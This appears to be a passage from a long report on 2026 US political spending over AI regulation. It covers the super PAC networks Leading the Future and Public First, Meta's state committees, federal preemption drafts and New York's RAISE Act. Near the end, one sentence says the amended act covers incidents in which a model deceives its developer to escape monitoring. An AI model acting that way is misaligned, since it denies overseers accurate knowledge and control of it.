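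Published totals for the network are often much higher than those in its filings. Fox News reported that Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025 and had over $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), the super PAC and its affiliates reported $49.6 million in cash at that point. In spring 2026, the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. The difference between the published totals and the filings could be unpaid pledges, gifts to the nonprofit, or both.

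### From a donation to an advertisement

Leading the Future, the main committee, reports gifts from donors such as Horowitz under their names but buys few advertisements itself. Transformer's tracker showed no independent expenditures by the committee as late as June 2026. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones.

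Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the end of October 2026, including $20 million to each of these affiliates, according to Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. As the primaries approached, transfers to each affiliate grew from $5 million in the first quarter of the year to $10 million in the second. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the main committee had $31.5 million left after the second round of transfers. Leading the Future also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee that The Tech Oversight Project (2026) expected to spend in the race for governor.

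The affiliate then pays for the advertisement. In a June report to the FEC (2026), American Mission listed two payments to Summit Ridge Media Group, of $101,980 and $118,636, for media production, media placement and text messages in Republican Kevin Hern's Oklahoma race. Think Big's report to the FEC (2026) from the same day lists a payment of $257,785 to Lantern Production Consultants for digital advertising. The reports do not show which firms wrote, filmed or placed the advertisements.

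A voter who watches the advertisement sees only the name of Think Big or American Mission. To trace the advertisement to Horowitz, she would have to find the transfer from Leading the Future in that committee's reports and then look up Leading the Future's reports. The reports are public, but few voters are likely to search them during a campaign.

Money can also go to Build American AI, the network's issue nonprofit. Common Dreams reported that it opposed state AI regulation and urged Congress to adopt a March 2026 White House plan to override state AI laws. According to a Tech Oversight Project press release, Wired reported that Build American AI had used outside firms to recruit left-of-centre influencers for undisclosed advertising on TikTok and Instagram. If the report is right, viewers did not see even the committee name that appears on an ordinary political advertisement.

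### Candidates and advertisements

Leading the Future spends most of its money supporting candidates. Citation Needed, Molly White's project tracking technology companies' political money, counted $24.7 million of independent expenditures by the network's three super PACs as of July 2026. About $9.3 million supported Republicans, $7.2 million supported Democrats, $8 million opposed Democrats, and none opposed Republicans. Scripps News reported that Think Big spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, so his primary appears to account for nearly all of the network's spending against candidates.

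Common Dreams, Fox News and Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported these examples of support:

| Candidates | Race | Spent or pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie Torres (D) | US House, New York | More than $982,000 |
| Melissa Bean (D) | US House, Illinois | More than $1.1 million |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | US House, Illinois | $1.4 million |
| Jace Yarbrough, Jessica Steinmann, Chris Gober and Tom Sell (R) | US House, Texas | $1.4 million in total |
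| Jim Kingston, Aaron Flint and Chris McGowan (R) | US House, Georgia, Montana and Iowa | $1.5 million pledged in total |
| Ty Masterson (R) | Governor, Kansas | $800,000 |
| Byron Donalds (R) | Governor, Florida | $5 million pledged |

Scripps News found that the network had spent money in 36 House and Senate races by late September. According to Jenkins, it had also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures.

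Many of these were primaries in safe seats. Fox News described the districts where Kingston, Flint and McGowan ran as reliably Republican, and Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates. Supporting likely winners gives a group access to people who will soon be in office and improves its win record, but their victories are weak evidence that the money affected the result.

The advertisements follow Fairshake's practice. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by AI-funded super PACs. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission called Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Neither advertisement mentioned AI. Super PACs linked to Public First, the rival network, also changed their message about Trump to suit the audience. The Tech Oversight Project had catalogued more than 175 AI-funded advertisements by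 August, and Jenkins reported that most did not discuss AI.

This makes sense for the funders. They want a candidate who will vote their way on AI, but voters may choose that candidate because of housing or immigration. AI is also unpopular. In an NBC News poll cited by Common Dreams, 56 percent of respondents viewed it negatively. However, the winner gets no mandate on AI policy, and neither side can learn from the result what voters think about it.

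An early advertisement in the campaign against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, a report by NPR.

According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House disliked the industry's donations to Leading the Future because the group also supported Democrats. In March 2026, a former White House official announced a rival group, Innovation Council Action, which claimed to have $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer could find no election spending by Innovation Council Action.

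### The Delaware companies

Summit Ridge and Lantern receive almost all the money that American Mission and Think Big spend. The Intercept found that American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million since December 2025 and that Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The payments total $38.7 million. Both companies are new and nominally based in Delaware, which requires little public information about a company's owners. Summit Ridge's address in the FEC filings is a private mailbox in Reno, Nevada.

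The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that argues for stricter campaign-finance enforcement, filed a complaint with the FEC on 5 May 2026. According to the center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big had by then paid Lantern over $6.4 million, 96.8 percent of its spending, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge over $4.1 million, 94.4 percent of its spending. Lantern and Summit Ridge registered on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began to spend millions on advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies listed mail centres as their official locations.

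The complaint is about who receives the super PACs' money. The Delaware companies do not hide the donors, who appear in public reports. Federal law requires a committee to report whom it pays and for what, but a committee that hires a real advertising agency can normally report the payment to the agency without listing every subcontractor. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern are not real agencies. They supposedly supply everything from advertising production to consulting, yet they have no visible business apart from the super PACs. The group wrote in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) that neither appeared to be a "bona fide commercial vendor" that dealt with its super PAC at arm's length.

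If the firms doing the work are established agencies, they could have reasons to avoid being named in the reports. The Campaign Legal Center suggested that some might not want publicity for working against AI regulation. It also noted that political consultants usually serve one party and face pressure not to work for a group that supports both. These motives are guesses. The timing of the registrations and the concentration of payments are much stronger evidence that someone designed the arrangement, though they do not prove whether it broke the law.

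Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, according to The Intercept. The dispute may go unresolved for a long time, because in October 2026 the FEC had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

### The aim: one federal framework

Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and it supports national rules in place of separate state laws. The network spends mainly on congressional elections because Congress could preempt California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and any similar state law with a single law.

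Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the network, told Jenkins that it would be "very difficult" to protect people and encourage innovation through piecemeal state laws. A developer usually offers one model across the country and cannot easily build a different version for each state. If the rules differ, it may have to follow the strictest, which lets legislators in one large state set policy for people who never voted for them. Rules can also conflict, and each extra set of reports costs money. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time for America's competitive position, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another group sceptical of regulation, argued that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws.

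Supporters of state laws answer, as Wiener did in 2024, that Congress has not acted. States can try different rules and copy what works. A federal law could also replace strong protections with weaker ones, or with none. SB 53's main duties fall only on companies large enough to afford a compliance department. The patchwork argument is more persuasive for the many state laws on hiring, deepfakes, privacy and chatbots, which can reach much smaller companies.

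The disagreement therefore depends heavily on what Congress would replace the state laws with. Public First Action says it opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", which leaves room for a strong federal law. Leading the Future also says it wants national protections for users. The two groups could still disagree for years about which federal rules are adequate.

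In the spring of 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Senators first softened the clause and then removed it on 1 July by a vote of 99 to 1. Leading the Future launched the following month. Supporters of preemption tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill at the end of the year.

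Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. He also directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the threat to funding was a way to make states reconsider. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia objected separately. By June 2026, the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

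Members of Congress tried again with proposals that included federal duties. In March 2026, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI systems for three years, while letting them regulate how people use those systems.

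In return, the House draft would have required developers with the most powerful models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and the results of their risk assessments. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every six months, with access to company records, staff and systems. Companies could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. These duties would have gone further than those in SB 53.

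A developer seeking minimal regulation might not prefer the House draft to the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety advocacy group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The federal transparency and audit duties, like the main limits on the states, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

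After Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act, a later bill she had written with Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build new models.

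Federal rules of this kind set a minimum that California or New York could exceed. They would do little for a company that objects to differing state rules, because the strictest state's rules would still matter most. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Even if the new Congress passed such a bill, the president, who has pushed for broader preemption, would still have to sign it.

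### Meta's committees in the states

Meta has tried to influence state laws more directly by funding campaigns for state office. The money comes from the company itself, unlike the Brockmans' gifts. Jenkins, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta-funded super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million in the 2026 election cycle on state candidates friendly to AI, including in California, Illinois and Texas.

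Meta divided its political spending among several committees. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California covers Meta's home state, while the American Technology Excellence Project works in other states. Forge the Future Project supports Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats in Illinois. Like American Mission and Think Big, these last two each target one party's voters.

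Meta and Google also jointly created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for state legislative candidates. Neither company answered Jenkins's request for comment.

State races are cheaper than races for Congress, and voters usually know less about the candidates. A few hundred thousand dollars would make little difference in a U.S. Senate race but can pay for most of the advertising in a state legislative primary. The winners vote on AI bills, and a company that helps elect members of both parties can expect lawmakers to listen to it whichever party controls the chamber. Meta also has many other interests in state legislation, including laws on children's use of social media, so it may support a candidate for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

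This money is harder for outsiders to track because the committees report to state agencies under different rules and deadlines, and tallies of federal spending leave them out. White's project counted $55.5 million spent by AI-focused PACs in federal races by August 2026. The Tech Oversight Project counted more than $20 million of additional AI money in state races, most of it from Meta and Google. Since that sum includes other donors, Meta had visibly spent less than a third of its planned $65 million by then. The states that attracted the most AI money were Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas.

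Jenkins describes Meta's committees as supporting candidates and names no sponsor of an AI safety bill whom they opposed. Leading the Future targeted Bores, the only sponsor in his account who faced a campaign of attacks. This reporting suggests that Meta and Leading the Future used different methods, but a committee can hurt a sponsor without naming her by paying for her opponent's advertisements. Ruling this out would require comparing the state filings for each race with the list of legislators who sponsored AI bills. The budgets also don't show how many of Meta's candidates won, or whether they would have won anyway.

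The Florida governor's race shows how hard it can be to infer a candidate's position from his backers. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds. Jenkins reported that Public First also ran advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Donalds had announced federal legislation to regulate data centres and signalled support for a state AI bill of rights. At least one of the two networks had either misjudged him or decided to spend money on the goodwill of a likely winner who disagreed with it.

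## Public First and the money on the sponsors' side

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced Public First in November 2025, about three months after Leading the Future's launch. They wanted to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards and to counter the industry's $100 million fund, according to a National Review article that the Institute for Family Studies excerpted. The blogger danieleth wrote in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that they planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections.

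### What the network does

The network's parent is Public First Action, an issue nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Public First PAC is bipartisan and passes money to the other two. Leading the Future has a similar structure, but its parent is a super PAC and must disclose its donors.

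In February 2026, Public First Action began sending a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), it covers transparency, children's safety, effects on workers, national security, whistleblower protections and how to divide authority over AI between the federal government and the states. Many of these subjects have little to do with frontier models. One of the network's first advertisements supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. The network later supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

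Carson told CNBC that if Congress produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". After the November elections, the network set out its plans in a memo. *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a Russian-language article, summarised them. The network wants federal AI laws in 2027 that leave states free to make their own rules, and it hopes to make AI a main issue in 2028 races from the presidency down to state legislatures. The article's headline attributes the campaign to Anthropic, but the memo came from Public First Action and its PACs.

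The network also tries to change Republican opinion between elections. In July 2026, it started a $15 million project to build support for safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Carson has said the network's purpose is to protect legislators. "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," he said in June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In the deterrence models, this is a promise to reduce a sponsor's losses if a hostile group attacks her. It can reassure many legislators at once because the network spends money only when an attack comes, but each legislator has to believe that Public First would have enough money left and would choose to spend it on her. By 22 October, the network had spent $13.2 million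 supporting Bores, more than half of its reported election spending. This made the promise more credible but also showed how expensive it could be to keep.

danieleth, who favours regulation, predicted that Public First could compete with a richer opponent. The first advertisements in a race usually do more than later ones, and most voters already wanted stricter rules. Politicians had also always known that AI companies could spend heavily, so a large fund on the other side would surprise them more. He was writing before either network had tested its strength in a primary.

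Public First can threaten candidates too. Molly White told NPR, in a report WYSU republished, that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

### Where the money comes from

Carson claimed in April that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash over the industry's spending against candidates who supported regulation.

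Public filings confirm only part of this. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a tracker of FEC data, showed $23.3 million of independent expenditures by the three super PACs as of 22 October, but only $12.9 million of receipts. The receipts are clearly incomplete, since Axios found that Jobs and Democracy PAC alone had received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter, much more than the tracker records. After the election, Public First put its midterm spending at more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The difference could include late advertising and work by the nonprofit that is missing from the super PACs' filings.

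The largest donors whose names are public are Anthropic and several AI researchers:

| Donor | Amount | Whose money | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $20 million | Company | Public First Action |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | $20 million | Company | Public First Action |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1 million | Personal | Public First PAC |
| Peter Lofgren, Anthropic | $999,900 | Personal | The network's super PACs |
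| Shauna Kravec, Anthropic | $500,000 | Personal | The network's super PACs |
| Michael Cohen, University of California, Berkeley | $500,000 | Personal | The network's super PACs |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic | $400,000 | Personal | The network's super PACs |
| Nicholas Joseph, Anthropic | $250,000 | Personal | The network's super PACs |

Citation Needed groups the gifts from Amodei and other Anthropic staff, about $3.15 million in total, under Anthropic's name, so a reader could easily mistake the total for a company donation.

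Accounts also differ on how much of the network's money comes from Anthropic. Scripps News reported that the company had supplied half of Public First Action's $80 million. That share seems to be based on Anthropic's total after its July gift and a June fundraising figure. A person familiar with the matter told Axios at the end of June that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, which was at most a quarter of the total then.

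### What Anthropic's gifts may pay for

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift on 12 February, it wrote that Public First Action would support public education about AI, promote safeguards, help keep America ahead, and work with politicians of any party who shared the group's priorities. Anthropic did not mention any restriction on election spending in the announcement.

Journalists understood this as campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the money to back candidates. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), gave the same impression.

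Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected that account. Transformer's follow-up, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, quoted the terms as barring use of the money to "influence federal elections". Taken literally, those words would not have barred using the money in state races.

Anthropic (2026) gave a broader description when it announced the second gift on 21 July. It said that both donations were exclusively for Public First Action's education and policy work and could not be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. This is the clearest statement of the terms and comes from the donor, but the announcement does not reproduce the agreement.

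A gift that can't be spent on elections can still help a group spend more on them. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million in unrestricted money and plans to spend half on public education. If a donor gives it $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can use that gift for the education and move the $15 million it had set aside to elections. The gift may also increase the amount it can legally spend on elections, since an issue nonprofit may not make elections its main activity. The public record doesn't show whether Public First Action changed its budget in this way.

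Education is also hard to separate from campaigning. On the day of Anthropic's first gift, Public First Action launched an advertisement in Tennessee supporting two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor. An advertisement can praise a candidate's bill without asking anyone to vote for her. Anthropic did not say in either of its announcements whether its money could pay for this kind of advertisement.

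These terms do not apply to Anthropic's other political spending. According to WYSU, the company spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times what it had spent a year earlier and more than OpenAI's $1.02 million. In April it formed AnthroPAC, a conventional employee-funded PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

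Shortly before the November election, Anthropic also gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts in California. Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), citing the New York Post, reported that $525,000 of this went to the state party. A party spokeswoman said the contributions would help "elect Democrats up and down the ballot". Anthropic therefore used company money to support one party's electoral work, even though it bars Public First Action from spending the money it donates to the group on elections.

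### What the public still does not know

If Public First's fundraising claims are accurate, undisclosed donors had given it more than $50 million by the end of June. Some of that money paid for election advertising. Transformer calculated that the nonprofit had sent at least $5.5 million to the super PACs by its April report. Anthropic's gift could not be used this way, so the money must have come from other, undisclosed donors. The same reasoning applies to the nearly $10 million that followed in the second quarter.

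Transformer, which had supported SB 1047, criticised the network for demanding transparency from AI companies while hiding its own donors. It noted that Leading the Future named everyone who gave to its super PAC, though not the donors to its nonprofit. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, and its spokesman did not answer when Transformer asked how much of its money it could spend on elections. Cohen told Transformer that routing gifts through a nonprofit seemed "pretty standard". He had given directly to a super PAC because he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending.

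Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also donated. Without names and amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether the network depends mainly on a few wealthy people with shares in AI companies or on a wider group.

### Is this industry money too?

Anthropic develops frontier models, so it has a financial interest in how the government regulates them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups it with OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among the companies, executives and investors who stand to profit from AI, and counts more than $180 million in gifts from such donors to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. In the NPR report that WYSU carried, White said the conflict between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

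Regulation could help Anthropic by costing its rivals more, as SB 1047 might have done. In July, Anthropic also called for tighter export controls on chips and for measures against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Those policies would mainly burden chip makers and foreign developers, and would protect Anthropic's products from imitation. The company might also win customers if concern about safety grew, because it has built much of its reputation on taking safety seriously.

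In its February announcement, Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit, writing that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It said transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. By July it was asking for other rules that would also apply to it: mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and, eventually, a government power to slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

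The exemption for smaller developers is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to keep start-ups out of the market. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wants an advantage over OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would fall under the same rules. A company can benefit from a rule that binds it if compliance costs its competitors more.

Anthropic's support for transparency laws reveals little about its motive, because those laws mostly require things it already did. Its response to a rule that threatened to hurt it more than its competitors would be more informative. For example, Congress might consider a mandatory pre-release review when Anthropic had the strongest model ready to sell. If the company lobbied for the review and accepted the delay, commercial advantage would be a poor explanation. Its stated motive would be less credible if it sought an exemption, or if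 it stopped supporting a power to block releases once a bill containing one had a chance of passing.

Anthropic's letters and proposed amendments are better evidence of its motives than its announcements, because calling for strict rules carries little risk while Congress is unlikely to pass them. Anthropic asked California to remove penalties from SB 1047 that applied before any harm had occurred, which could mean that it wanted to limit its own liability or that it thought the penalties were badly designed. Researchers could also compare what each developer spends to comply with SB 53, and check whether Anthropic's positions shift as its place in the market changes.

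The donations from staff at other AI companies are hard to explain as an attempt to help Anthropic, because those donors were supporting rules on their own employers. The donations suggest that concern about safety motivates part of the network, but they are weak evidence of Anthropic's own motives for giving.

### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, a separate super PAC, began in June 2026 with money from technology workers, labour unions and parents. Its founders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, are Democratic organisers. It had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million during the election cycle, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). Its filing showed nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June, so the $5 million may have included pledges or money it had already spent. Thomas has said that the group has no large corporate donors, which distinguishes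 it from both bigger networks.

Guardrails Alliance also opposes candidates more readily than Public First does. By 22 October, Public First's super PACs had spent about $22 million supporting candidates and $838,300 opposing others, all of them Republicans. Earlier that month, Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates Leading the Future had supported. They were the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez in California (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

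This strategy could turn Leading the Future's support into a liability. A candidate cannot stop a super PAC from advertising on her behalf, but she can publicly reject its help, and in April several advocacy groups asked a number of Democrats to do so. Guardrails Action, apparently a sister organisation, made a more direct threat in October. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that it sent politicians a letter warning that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. The threat is backed by much less money than Leading the Future has.

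Guardrails Alliance has also helped rally technology workers, who can pressure political donors at their own companies. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman backed out of a planned second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. The canceled donation was about five times the size of Guardrails Alliance's starting fund.

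## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it, and in December she signed it on condition that legislators rewrite most of it. By then, Leading the Future had announced that it would spend millions to keep the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress.

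### The bill the legislature passed

Bores, a Democrat with a master's degree in computer science, won his Assembly seat in 2022 after working at the data analytics company Palantir and several start-ups. He wrote the bill with Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator from Brooklyn. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores acted because he thought AI companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

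Bores gave the leading developers two drafts before he introduced the bill, and some of them sent detailed comments. After many rounds of revision, he dropped provisions that the industry especially disliked, including outside audits, according to Politico Magazine's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). A start-up founder close to Bores recalled warning him that his industry contacts were "not your friends".

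The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, defined a frontier model by SB 1047's main threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Its duties applied to developers that had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

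Most of the duties resembled those in SB 1047. Developers had to publish a redacted safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, keep detailed test records and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

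The bill was narrower than SB 1047, with no shutdown requirement, no annual audit, no checks on the customers of computing clusters and no whistleblower protections. But unlike SB 1047, it did not reserve its largest penalties for violations that caused actual harm or posed an imminent threat.

### The lobbying against it

The most active opponent was the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported in June that the network was sending legislators a memo against the RAISE Act and other AI bills. In the memo, the network supported rules for "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but argued that these bills went much further.

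Transformer traced some of the network's spending through state records and advertising databases. In 2025, the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One firm promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting local advocates and organising petitions. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its advertisements appeared more than 6 million times through Google and about 2 million on Facebook. Some offered a form letter to send to the governor, a method Andreessen Horowitz had used in California.

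The advertisements presented the act as a threat to start-ups, but it would have imposed duties only on those that spent more than $100 million on computing. A few well-funded companies might have reached that threshold before earning any revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever.

After the bill passed, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto. The trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice also opposed the bill in a joint letter with seven other signatories, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said the bill would squander the state's lead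 in AI. The AI Alliance, whose members include universities, spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against it, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

The largest companies' spending is harder to determine. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. A companion article, *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), noted that Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, though registration does not show which changes a company wanted.

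When Hochul signed the bill, Gounardes's office claimed in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that it had survived "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Journalists tied only a few hundred thousand dollars of spending to the act, and some of that went to fighting other bills. Their total excludes whatever Alphabet and Meta spent, so the claim could still be true.

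### What changed before Hochul signed it

New York governors can bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor agrees to sign the original text, and legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill that amends it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that these "chapter amendments" can range from technical corrections to a major weakening of the law.

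In the second week of December, Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its entire text crossed out. She had replaced it with language nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). AI companies and start-ups had been urging her to bring the act closer to that law. MultiState wrote that she reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused the changes.

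City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that the sponsors won back several provisions. They restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15-day deadline. They also obtained a new state office to oversee the law and a requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they handle risks. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, and legislators introduced the promised amendments in the 2026 session.

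The amending bill, which the New York State Senate published as S. 8828, repealed the original article and replaced it.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some models trained on their outputs | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
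| Severe harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Release of unsafe models | Not allowed if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
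| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The start date comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amended law requires reports of fewer incidents than the first text, though the reporting deadlines look similar. The first text required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The amended text lists theft of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also adds one kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and thereby raises the risk of catastrophe.

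The revenue test excludes companies that spend heavily on training but earn little, such as a well-funded start-up or some Chinese developers. These companies must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause names only large developers. The new definition could also cover some companies that the first version would have missed. As computing gets cheaper, a rich company will eventually be able to train a model with 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, which would have kept it outside the first version.

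The amended law also gave the state some powers that were not in the original text. Large developers must register with the new office, pay for its work and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. As the sponsors said, these additions make the law stronger than SB 53. But the version the legislature passed restricted which models companies could release, while the final law mainly requires them to publish a safety plan and follow it.

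The companies that asked for a law like California's got most of what they wanted. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result, and Leading the Future accepted it, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Lobbying probably contributed, since Hochul's draft closely matched the industry's request. She had other reasons to copy SB 53. California's enacted law gave her a ready-made text, and a matching law would weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state rules. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) noted that she signed eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, which threatened New York with a federal lawsuit.

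### Leading the Future names its target

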